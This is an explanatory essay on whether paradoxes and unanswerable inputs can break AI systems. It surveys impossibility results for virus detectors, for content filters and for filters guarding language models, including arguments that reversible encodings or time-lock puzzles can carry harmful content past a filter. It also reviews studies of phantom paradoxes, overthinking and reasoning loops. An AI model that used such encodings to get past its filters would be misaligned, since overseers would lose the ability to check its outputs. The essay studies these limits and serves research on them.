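Developers could also keep the detector and its verdicts secret, so that an attacker can't write a program that acts against them. This makes the detector's mistakes harder to find, but it doesn't make the detector perfect, because Evans's version of the proof holds even when the program has no access to the verdict. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since an attacker who can submit programs may learn a lot from which ones get through.

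Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, change the question the detector has to answer. They first try a third verdict, "meaningless", and find that Cohen's program would receive it. They then propose a tool that judges one course of action at a time. A program uses the tool to check whether it is safe to do P. If the answer is yes, the program does P, and if not, it does something else. The verdict concerns only P, not the whole program, so the program can no longer make the verdict false by acting against it.

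Bergstra and Ponse prove that such a tool can exist for programs that can be in only a fixed, finite number of states. The tool checks these states one by one, so its work grows in proportion to their number. The proof doesn't hold if the program has unlimited memory, or if running forever counts as a hazard. The tool also stops checking once the program calls on something outside its control, so a "safe" verdict doesn't cover what happens after that. The bypass is sound, but it answers a narrower question than Cohen's.

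Evans points out that real computers have finite memory, too, so even the halting problem is solvable for them in theory. If a computer has run for more steps than it has possible states, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. But with just 16 kilobytes of memory, the number of possible states has more than 39,000 digits, so no one could wait that long.

A more practical option is to control what a program does while it runs. Cohen argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour is also undecidable. His example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, and whether it does so depends on its input, so the detector has to evaluate the input. Evans is more optimistic, and sees no theoretical reason why a system that detects and disrupts malicious behaviour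 couldn't be perfect. He thinks the difficulty is defining malicious behaviour without forbidding useful behaviour. The two positions are compatible if the monitor does not have to predict anything. A system can block every attempt to change a protected file without predicting which programs will try, but it can't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones unless someone has defined the difference.

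### Why a smarter filter has the same limit

Cohen's proof does not depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to a list of forbidden phrases and to a superintelligent program. A smarter detector, E, may be able to judge the program that defeated D by running D, seeing its verdict and working out what the program will do next. But another program can run E and act against E's verdict. Using D and E together does not help, because the combination is also a detector and can be defeated in the same way. Letting the detector improve itself before it answers does not help either, because the improvement procedure is part of the detector.

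Intelligence can still reduce the number of mistakes that matter. The theorem implies that a detector which always answers will be wrong about infinitely many programs, because otherwise its makers could list the exceptions and correct them all. Those programs can still be rare, as powers of ten are among the whole numbers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will ever write one. When an ordinary virus scanner misses a virus, a likely reason is that the virus is new or well disguised, which has nothing to do with the halting problem.

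The theorem leaves open whether the detector gives a wrong answer or no answer, and designers can choose between these with a time limit. It does not imply a dramatic breakdown, so people who cite the halting problem to show that a paradox could disable any AI are claiming more than Turing or Cohen proved.

### How far the limit applies to text

A text message normally does nothing when a filter reads it, so it can't act against the filter's verdict the way Cohen's program does. Consider the message "This filter will judge this message to be false." A filter that had to judge whether the message is true would be wrong either way. But a filter for harmful content can correctly let it through, since the sentence harms no one whether it is true or false.

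The same problem arises when the text describes a program. Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no filter can correctly judge every program description by what the program would do. They call filtering text by its content semantic censorship, and filtering it by patterns in the text syntactic censorship. They concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real inputs, outputs and memories are finite. There are only finitely many messages up to a given length, so if each has a correct verdict, a complete list of verdicts exists in principle, though it would be far too long to use.

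Their second theorem holds for messages of limited length. It assumes that a language model can apply any reversible transformation to its output when a user asks, such as translating it into a private code, and that the user may have a way to reverse it that the filter lacks. It also assumes that a coded text counts as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the recipient can decode it. Under these assumptions, any permitted text could be a forbidden one in code, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

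The argument's weakness is its assumption that a text must be forbidden if it could carry a harmful message. By that standard, a prison censor would have to block every letter, because "the weather is lovely" might be a signal. A real censor judges how likely that is, and can be right most of the time. A filter may also see the conversation that led to the output, which the theorem leaves out. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be unable to carry out every transformation accurately, although software tools can make up for this. The theorem covers only outputs, but it does show that a filter that sees an output alone cannot guarantee that its meaning is harmless. Glukhov and colleagues recommend adding ordinary security measures, such as limits on who may use a model and for what.

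*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether a filter can do its job with less computation than the model it protects. Its main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but no one can solve without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it. The theorem also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's inner workings when in use, and must accept nearly all prompts from a large and varied supply of harmless ones. Under these assumptions, there are models for which no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

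The words "there are models" limit what the theorem means for any actual product. Ball and colleagues prove it by constructing a model whose behaviour, they admit, may be contrived. They nevertheless conclude that "filtering harmful inputs without access to the LLM's internals is, in principle, impossible" (an LLM is a large language model). That is true if it means that no method of building fast filters is guaranteed to work for every possible model. It does not follow that every existing model has prompts its filter can't recognise, or that an attacker could find them. Ball and colleagues argue that the result still deserves to be taken seriously because attackers have exploited seemingly artificial weaknesses before, as in a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that cost more than 60 million dollars.

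Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check a model's answers. For every model, there is a second model that takes about as long to run and whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But in the proof, they choose both the second model and the standard of harm. They point out that a filter for answers is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is more relevant to answers such as a complicated business plan whose harmful effects no one can see from the text.

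The theorem about prompts bears on the claim that a capable AI would ignore hostile inputs, because the theorem's main assumption is that the model is more capable than the filter. If a company makes its model more capable but keeps the same small filter, the model may be able to interpret prompts that the filter can't, which makes the whole system harder to protect.

One remedy is a filter as capable as the model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals and could check the plans of other systems. They acknowledge that it would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues object that a company with an AI that capable and trustworthy would have no reason to use the untrusted one, and that an untrustworthy filter would itself need checking. But a capable filter could be worth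 having even if it can't replace the model. It may be good at judging a plan without being able to carry it out, and a system that can only answer "allow" or "block" is easier to trust than one that can send emails and spend money.

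## What does a language model do with a paradox?

If you type the liar sentence into a chatbot, it will usually name the paradox and explain why neither "true" nor "false" works as an answer, rather than crash. But a model can misjudge statements that refer to one another. In October 2026, for *Phantom Paradoxes*, Ji Ho Bae tested four open models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models often reported a contradiction in statements that had a consistent solution.

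### Why the model keeps going

Language models of the usual design process text in a fixed number of layers, each of which does arithmetic on long lists of numbers and passes the results to the next. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and Google's smaller Gemma-2-9B has 42. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. The work per token increases somewhat as the text gets longer, because the model takes earlier tokens into account, but it does not depend on whether the text makes sense. As Bae notes in *When Self-Reference Fails to Close* (2026), the model has to produce an output after the last layer even if a sentence has no consistent truth value. It has no step like the one that makes standard Prolog loop forever on "p if not p".

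No step in this process requires the model to decide whether the liar sentence is true. After the words "The sentence 'This sentence is false' is", a model might give "a" a probability of 30%, "neither" 20% and "true" 5%, and these figures do not contradict one another. If the model writes "so it is true" and, a line later, "so it is false", the program keeps running as usual. Explosion does not follow, because the model has no rule for deriving every statement from a contradiction, but it also has no rule that keeps it from writing something false.

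Training also helps. Philosophers have discussed the liar paradox for more than two thousand years, and a model's training text includes encyclopedia articles and forum threads about it. The model can therefore give a sensible answer by continuing the text the way such discussions usually do.

The fixed number of layers limits how much a model can work out before it writes the next token. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, list limited depth and one-way processing among the features that may prevent models from fully examining their own operation. If a problem takes many steps, the model has to work through them in the text it writes.

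### Recognising a famous paradox

A model that handles a famous paradox well may be recalling what people have written about it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, looked for signs of this with Moore's paradox. The philosopher G. E. Moore illustrated the paradox with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Unlike the liar sentence, this one can be true, since rain does not depend on anyone's beliefs, but it is strange for someone to assert it.

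They gave 12 models sentences of this kind about 200 facts and asked whether the speaker, Robin, made sense. Overall, the models judged the sentences more sensible than outright contradictions and less sensible than ordinary statements, as people do. Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent commercial model from Anthropic, was an exception when its reasoning was switched on. Paraphrasing the sentences did not make the models more willing to accept them, so the models were not just matching a memorised string of words. The models also took context into account. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and by 40 with it off.

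Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models got these results by reasoning about what Robin believes. They asked each model what it could say in various situations, and what situation a speaker might be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, the evidence shows that a statement is true, but the speaker still believes it is false. In the speaker's role, the models would say only that the statement was false, but in the listener's role, they accepted that this speaker might say the paradoxical sentence. These answers are inconsistent, and such inconsistencies became more frequent with reasoning on. Haiku and Alibaba's Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

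Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. That is fine for a known paradox, and people also recognise the liar paradox from memory. But memory helps little with a new set of statements that only looks like a paradox.

### Three statements and one solution

Suppose that three people each make one statement:

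- A says, "What B says is true."
- B says, "What C says is false."
- C says, "What A says is false, and what B says is true."

This has a solution, though it looks as tangled as the exchange between Max and Agnes. Suppose that A's statement is true. Then B's is true as well, so C's is false. This is consistent, because C's statement claims that A's is false.

Now suppose A's statement is false. Then B's is false too, so C's must be true. But C claims B's statement is true, and it isn't. This case fails, so only one of the eight possible assignments works: A and B are right, and C is wrong.

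We can't find this solution by settling the statements one at a time. A's value depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on both A's and B's, so none of the three statements is grounded in Kripke's sense. We found the solution by guessing and checking. Bae compares this to the equation x = 2x − 3, where the solution is x = 3 but repeatedly replacing x with 2x − 3 won't find it.

Bae suspected that when language models fail to settle statements step by step, they take this as a sign of contradiction. Bae calls the resulting mistake a phantom paradox.

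### Testing for phantom paradoxes

Bae's main test used 56 circular systems of four to six statements. The models had to explain briefly, then say whether a particular statement was true, false, underdetermined (both values are possible) or part of an inconsistent system. A program had checked every possible assignment of true and false and found that exactly one works in each system, so "inconsistent" was always wrong.

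A wrong answer could have many causes, so Bae built several comparisons. One is a grounded twin, which has the same solution and nearly the same wording but no circle. In the example above, we could replace B's words with a statement that is given as true. Then B is right, which makes A right, which makes C wrong, and a model can settle the three in that order.

A constraint twin keeps the logic but describes bits that equal 0 or 1, without mentioning truth or statements. The requirement that A and B have the same truth value becomes two conditions: at least one of "bit A equals 0" and "bit B equals 1" holds, and at least one of "bit A equals 1" and "bit B equals 0" holds. If models struggled only because the logic is hard, they should call these twins inconsistent just as often as the originals.

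A language model assigns a likelihood to any text, and models tend to do worse on some kinds of unlikely text. For the last comparison, Bae therefore matched each circular system, where possible, with a grounded version to which the same model assigned about the same likelihood. This added little, because every model already assigned the circular systems a higher likelihood than their grounded twins, and in 159 of 171 cases the matching version was the grounded twin itself.

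### Which models made the mistake

On average, the models gave the false verdict "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for grounded twins. The difference was 36.4 points for constraint twins and 37.1 for the versions with matched likelihood. The models answered 32% of the circular systems correctly, compared with 72% of the grounded twins. The four models differed a great deal:

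| Model | False "inconsistent", circular | False "inconsistent", grounded twin | False "inconsistent", constraint twin | Correct, circular | Correct, grounded twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% |

The effect is clearest in Gemma and the larger Llama. The smaller Llama also called almost half of the grounded twins inconsistent, so its problem is much broader. Its 11.6-point difference could be due to chance. Qwen made the mistake least often, though it is the smallest of the four.

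The constraint twins were harder, with only 18% correct. But the models' most common error there was "underdetermined", so difficulty alone does not explain the false contradictions. The word "true" does not explain them either, because the effect was about as large when Bae replaced the statements with registers that are on or off.

A smaller test used everyday sentences. Qwen correctly classified every liar sentence as inconsistent and every version of "This sentence is true" as underdetermined. But it wrongly classified as inconsistent all eight sentences like this one: "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." This sentence cannot be true, because it would then also be false. It can consistently be false, because its first half is then false, which makes the whole sentence false. Qwen apparently failed to distinguish a sentence that makes a contradictory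 claim, which is simply false, from one that has no consistent truth value. Bae treats this test only as supporting evidence, because it is small and most of the effect came from sentences whose content is contradictory.

### Looking inside the models

Because the models are open, Bae could also record the lists of numbers that each layer produces. Earlier researchers had found that these numbers often carry information about whether a statement is true. To find this information, Bae gave each model 64 true arithmetic statements and 64 false ones, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages is called a truth direction. Any new text can then be scored by how far its numbers lie toward the "true" side.

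Bae then computed this score at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. If we pick one system where the right answer is "true" and another where it is "false", a useless score would put the true one higher half of the time. For grounded twins, the score put the true one higher 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. For circular systems, it did so 44% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

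The models scored 52% to 60% on the constraint twins, little better than chance, but rarely called them inconsistent. Bae concludes that a phantom paradox arises only when statements are about each other's truth and the model has not settled a value. On this account, the models follow a rule of thumb that is right about the liar sentence but wrong about every circular system that has a solution.

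This explanation is plausible, but the internal measurements do not prove it. Bae did not change the numbers inside a model to see whether the verdict would change. Among the circular systems, a weaker truth signal went with more "inconsistent" verdicts in Qwen and the larger Llama, but not in the other two models. A model may also represent the answer in a form that this method misses. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites earlier work showing that truth does not lie along a single direction, and that a measure fitted on affirmative statements fails on negated ones.

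The main tests did not support two of Bae's other predictions, that circular systems would cause larger changes in a model's later layers and that they would spread its attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens, more widely. Bae also expected constraint twins to resemble grounded twins on the internal measures, but their truth scores differed.

An earlier version of the same paper, *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*, reported in April 2026 that paradoxes disperse a model's attention and destabilise its internal computation. It compared paradoxes with different sentences, such as "This sentence has five words". When Bae compared systems with nearly the same wording in October, the difference in attention was tiny and went the other way. The October systems had solutions, unlike the April paradoxes, so the second study does not exactly repeat the first. Still, it suggests that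 differences in wording explain at least part of the earlier result. The April version also found more contradictory outputs for paradoxes, but it identified these by looking for answers with both affirmative and negative words, which a correct explanation of the liar paradox could easily contain.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, gave seven commercial models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that this is false. Each task ended with a question about whether the puzzle caused any internal conflict, and another language model rated the answers for self-awareness. The ratings were higher when the researchers had first told the model to keep focusing on its own focus. The experiment measured how models talk about themselves after certain instructions. It does not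 show that a paradox made any of them work less well, because the researchers did not score whether the answers were correct or compare paradoxes with ordinary puzzles.

### When the information is there but the answer is wrong

A model can misclassify statements even when its internal numbers distinguish them correctly. In an exploratory test from August 2026, Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, labelled 12 of 15 ordinary false statements "contradiction". An ordinary false statement, such as "Paris is in Spain", could have been true, whereas a contradiction, such as "Some triangles have four sides", could not. Yet a direction fitted to the model's internal numbers perfectly separated impossible statements from merely false ones, even on topics left out of the fitting. By the same internal measures, impossible statements were closer to nonsensical ones than to ordinary falsehoods. The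 test used one small model and a few dozen statements, so the perfect score may not hold up elsewhere.

*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) describes a related gap for questions whose structure rules out an answer. Across 11 models, the internal signal for such questions had a similarity of only 0.087 to the signal for refusing harmful requests, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It partly matched the signal associated with pointing out the problem, with a similarity of 0.40. Models rarely used standard refusal language for these questions, even when they recognised that something was wrong.

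A model may detect that a question is impossible and answer it anyway, so recognising a bad input may not be enough to make a model ignore it. Developers have trained models to refuse harmful requests, but that training does not seem to carry over to impossible questions.

### How far Bae's result reaches

*Phantom Paradoxes* is a preprint by a single author, Bae, who first noticed the effect in a small pilot with the same four models. Bae then fixed the main tests before collecting any answers for the full study, which left little room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in groups, only 175 got the same verdict. But for circular systems, verdicts changed to "inconsistent" as often as they changed from it, so the average effect remained.

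The more serious limit is the choice of models. The four models have between 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and none is a frontier model or specialises in reasoning. There are only 16 to 64 ways to assign true or false to four to six statements, so a model that writes long reasoning could check them all. Qwen, which tended to reason at length, was the most accurate of the four. I would not assume that today's best systems have the same error rates, and Bae acknowledges that closed and reasoning models may behave differently. Zheng and colleagues included a recent commercial model, but Moore's paradox involves no circle of statements, so we cannot infer from their results whether such models report phantom paradoxes.

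### What a false alarm costs

The first premise of the popular claim is that a system recognises an input for what it is, which means noticing real paradoxes without mistaking other inputs for them. Bae's models were not very good at this. They called 64% of the inconsistent circular systems inconsistent, but also 43% of those with at least one solution. At these rates, about two out of three "inconsistent" verdicts across all 144 circular systems in the study were wrong.

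Statements that depend on each other are common in rules and technical specifications. Suppose a company's remote-work policy applies exactly when its insurance policy does. The insurance policy applies exactly when the office policy does not. The office policy applies exactly when the insurance policy does and the remote-work policy does not. These rules have the same structure as the puzzle about A, B and C, so the remote-work and insurance policies apply and the office policy does not. If an employee asks an AI assistant whether the remote-work policy applies, the right answer is yes. An assistant that dismissed the policies as a paradox would look careful, but it would not give the employee that answer.

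Ordinary contradictions can also be worth keeping. If one customer writes that a shop was closed on Monday and another that she bought bread there on Monday, both could be right, since the shop may have closed at noon. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on finding such explanations and found that longer reasoning was associated with less success. This doesn't show that the length caused the failures, because harder pairs of statements may have led to longer reasoning. But it is a reason to doubt that more reasoning will always help a model resolve an apparent contradiction.

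Bae suggests translating rules that refer to each other into constraints and giving these to a solver, a program that searches for assignments that meet every condition. The solver is essential, because when the models had to handle the constraints themselves, their accuracy on the solvable systems fell from 32% to 18%, and the share of inconsistent systems they identified fell from 64% to 16%. Someone also has to check the translation, since the solver will solve the wrong problem if the model has misstated a rule.

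Bae also recommends that tests of how models handle paradoxes include circular systems with solutions. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by answering "paradox" whenever one statement mentions the truth of another.

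## Can an unanswerable input keep a model reasoning without end?

For *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae asked the models for a brief explanation and a verdict. A reasoning model may write far more before it answers, and it has to end that reasoning itself by generating an end marker. The marker's probability, like any other token's, depends on the text so far. Developers mostly train reasoning models on problems that have answers, so the marker tends to become likely once the text looks like a finished solution. An unanswerable question may never lead to such text.

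Each token takes very little compute, but the total adds up if the end marker stays unlikely. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of stopping after each paragraph. It will then write 20 paragraphs on average (1 / 0.05). If a confusing question lowers the chance to 1%, the average rises to 100. Real models don't have a constant chance of stopping, but the example shows that a question can make a model use much more compute without trapping it. The reasoning can't continue forever, because a token budget or the limit on how much text the model can handle will end it.

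People may say a model "got stuck" when it reasons for a long time before answering, writes the same text over and over, or runs out of budget before it answers. These outcomes have different causes, but they can overlap. For example, a model that starts repeating itself will often continue until its budget runs out.

### Questions with a missing premise

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ill-posed questions that lack a necessary fact. Each question would have exactly one logical answer if that fact were included, but has none or more than one without it.

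The researchers prepared 990 of these questions. Fifty were formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and 300 were elementary school problems that ended with a question from a different problem. The other 640 were harder problems, 58 of them at competition level, each with a fact removed. Five ordinary language models and seven reasoning models answered the questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each response pointed out that information was missing and either declined to answer or asked for it.

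The reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing. These are some of the results for the 582 harder problems below competition level:

| Model | Type | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Ordinary | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
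| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

In one case, DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes and thousands of tokens on the question "What is the value of a?" and then answered 2.

Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking, whereas ordinary models quickly identify the problem, but the table only partly supports this. GPT-4o gave short responses, but it failed to point out the gap in more than half of the questions. And o1, a reasoning model, pointed out the gap slightly more often than any of the ordinary models. The effect on length is clear, but length doesn't show how well a model recognises a bad question.

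To find when doubts first appeared, Fan and colleagues also split the reasoning into steps at the blank lines and had GPT-4o check each step for doubt about whether the question could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its responses, on average at about the second step. Those responses averaged about 54 steps, and only 16.5% of them ended by pointing out the gap. After the first doubt, the model reread the question, guessed at what the user might have meant and questioned its own guesses. It used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response, compared with about 4 times for complete questions.

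This is a problem for the popular claim, which assumes that a system will set aside an input once it recognises that the input is bad. DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote almost at once that the input might be bad, then kept reasoning anyway. But a suspicion is weaker than a conclusion, and a model that writes "maybe" 45 times will express doubt about many things, including some questions that are fine.

Fan and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers in the right format, often with too little pressure to be brief. If every training problem has an answer, the model never earns a reward for giving up.

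The habit also spreads easily from one model to another. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model on text written by another. Fan and colleagues trained a small ordinary model on just 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to the unsolvable formulas. Afterward, it wrote longer answers to school problems, especially those with a missing premise, and it pointed out less often that the premise was missing.

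### Questions that contradict themselves

A contradiction in the question has a similar effect. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,200 mathematical problems with various errors. One problem describes a library of 50 books, with half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but also gives the German share as 20%. One response ignored the conflict and gave the number of Spanish books as 20. Another pointed it out, assumed that the later figure was correct and answered 15.

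Each problem came in a correct version, a flawed version and a flawed version with an instruction to check for errors. Without the instruction, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, reported the flaw only 40.5% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini reported it 4.0% of the time without the instruction and 74.2% with it, so it could find most of the flaws but usually didn't mention them unless asked to check.

On the easiest problems, adding a flaw raised o3-mini's average response from 328 tokens to 1,279, and DeepSeek-R1's from 956 to 2,590. When instructed to check for errors, DeepSeek-R1 used only 1,014 tokens on the flawed problems, barely more than on the correct ones. This suggests that DeepSeek-R1 found the flaw with little work, and that most of the extra text came from trying to answer anyway. The instruction helped o3-mini much less; it still used 1,023 tokens.

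The contradictions in these problems made models slower and less reliable, but did not cause explosion or an endless loop. Li and colleagues found that models detected direct contradictions more easily than errors hidden in a chain of reasoning, which is somewhat encouraging for the liar sentence because it contradicts itself openly. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures are a poor guide to how often today's best models overthink.

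### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, people found that asking popular chatbots whether there is a seahorse emoji could send them into a long series of corrections. There isn't one, although many people remember seeing one. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces the episode to a post on X on 6 September.

Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* describes several of the responses. GPT-5 said that the emoji existed, produced a fish, a unicorn or a dragon, acknowledged the mistake and tried again. One user watched it go through hundreds of emojis. Another response contained a "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", which was a unicorn, followed by "stop brain". Claude Sonnet 4 made the same mistake in a shorter response, while Google's AI Mode correctly answered that there is no such emoji.

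Tangermann blamed a desire to please the user, and heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* blamed a reluctance to admit not knowing. The independent researcher Theia Vogel sought a more mechanical explanation in the blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests that models may have picked up the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists from people in their training data, and may also have generalised from the many other sea animals that have emojis. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

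The false belief explains the "yes" but not the corrections that follow. In an explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, Brian Huang says that before a model writes an emoji, its last layer produces a list of numbers that roughly combines the ideas "seahorse" and "emoji". A final calculation compares this list with the tokens the model can write and, for a real emoji, finds a match. The seahorse has no match, so the model writes the nearest existing emoji instead, according to Spicker's (2026) summary of Vogel's findings in *The Model Has No Seahorse*. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can detect the mistake, and it tries again in the same way.

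The question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" has a correct answer, which is "no". The task became impossible only once the model had answered "yes" and had to produce the emoji. The model then identified every error, but each new attempt had the same flaw. Even so, the responses that Tangermann quotes were long but finite.

Newer models may still hold the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models voted on whether to display one. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, noted that there isn't one, but Kimi K2.5 presented a squid as the seahorse without acknowledging the mistake. The models were choosing between two messages, so the debate doesn't show whether any of them would still produce a long series of wrong emojis.

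### When the text really repeats

Some reasoning models do get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues investigated why in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), which was accepted for the 2026 meeting of ICML, a major machine learning conference. They tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high school students. They capped responses at 30,000 tokens and counted one as looping only if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

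The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, and as the temperature rises it chooses other tokens more often. Every model looped at temperature 0, and looping became rarer at higher temperatures.

Larger models looped less. At temperature 0, three models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76%, 49% and 37% of their responses, from smallest to largest. Distillation also made a big difference. Alibaba's QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its responses, while OpenThinker3-1.5B, a much smaller student trained on its output, looped in 30%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher, so the researchers conclude that the student's imperfect learning is a key cause.

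Harder problems also led to more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it and then kept repeating that they would now present it in plain text.

All of these problems had answers, so a model can get stuck without a paradox or a missing premise. Pipis and colleagues suggest that for a model of any size there may be problems hard enough to make it loop, but leave this conjecture for later research. If they are right, unanswerable questions might be especially likely to cause loops, because no step leads to a solution, though their experiments do not test this.

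### An easy step in place of a hard one

One reason a model may loop is that the next useful step is too hard for it to learn. Suppose that at a certain kind of point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The right step differs from problem to problem, but restating a fact is always easy. If a student can't tell which of five possible steps is right, it will learn to split the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Restating keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most likely choice.

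At temperature 0, the student therefore restates the fact, reaches the same kind of point and restates it again. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the student can't distinguish between n hard steps, each hard step gets (1 − p)/n, and the student loops if p is larger than this. When p is 30%, three indistinguishable hard steps are enough to cause a loop, because each gets about 23%.

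OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved much like this on a problem about sorting 12 letters into six two-letter words. It began sensibly, then repeated without stopping that a word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers took the text from just before the final loop and had the student and teacher each continue it five times at temperature 0. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. When each made another 50 attempts with some randomness, 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's.

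To isolate the effect, the researchers trained a small model to navigate a simple network of paths. The start led to a junction with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. In the training examples, the traveller moved toward the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30%. At temperature 0, the trained model kept moving between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, although choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

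### The same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the network task, the traveller in the training examples chose each of the five branches equally often and returned to the start after a wrong one. The trained model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but it tended to prefer the same branch each time it came back to the junction. At temperature 0, even a small preference decides every choice. On average, the model visited its most-visited branch almost 12 times, and it succeeded in only 44% of cases.

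The researchers compare this to OpenThinker3-1.5B's behaviour on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model made an error that led to a contradiction, identified the contradiction, started again and repeated the same error several times before changing its approach. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to Norman's breakdown in *Star Trek*, but here the problem was consistent and the contradiction came from the model's own reasoning.

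The researchers found that a language model repeating a sentence tends to become more confident in the repetition as it continues. Unlike in standard Prolog working on "p if not p", each repetition adds to the text the model reads and could in principle lead to a different next token. They reproduced this growing confidence by making just one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. Those examples rarely caused the trained model to start a loop, but once it was in one, the probability of continuing rose toward 100%.

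The researchers retrained the models after Taehyun Kim pointed out a data-handling error in the network experiments. The main conclusions held despite some changes in detail, and the error did not affect the tests on mathematical problems.

### Why a higher temperature is only a stopgap

Companies that publish reasoning models usually recommend a temperature high enough to prevent most loops. At that temperature, the model sometimes picks a less likely step, which may get it out of a loop, but it doesn't learn which step is right.

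In the network experiments, a temperature of 1 almost completely solved the problem when the model's only fault was a slight preference for certain branches. The model reached the goal about 99% of the time and took no longer than a perfect learner. A temperature of 1 helped much less when the right branch was hard to learn. Even in a version where the training examples also explored wrong branches, the model succeeded only about 72% of the time and needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. In the tests on contest problems, the students also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even though they rarely looped.

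A higher temperature can therefore turn endless repetition into long but finite reasoning. The user is more likely to get an answer, but may still pay for far more text than a better model would need.

Some evidence suggests that newer commercial models rarely loop in everyday use. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) had models correct computer-read Urdu handwriting using the original images. In one test, two open Qwen models produced loops in 3.37% and 1.42% of their outputs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 produced none. An output counted as a loop if a phrase of two to four words appeared three times, a much broader definition than the one Pipis and colleagues used. But the models differed in many ways besides capability, so the paper makes no claim about the cause, and correcting text is very different from answering a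 question that has no answer.

### What the extra tokens cost

Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246 tokens when a premise was missing, 2,020 more than the 1,226 it wrote when the premise was included. In November 2026, Willison (2026) put the price of output from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $10 per million tokens. At that price, the extra tokens would cost about 2 cents. Assuming a speed of 100 tokens per second, they would take about 20 seconds to write.

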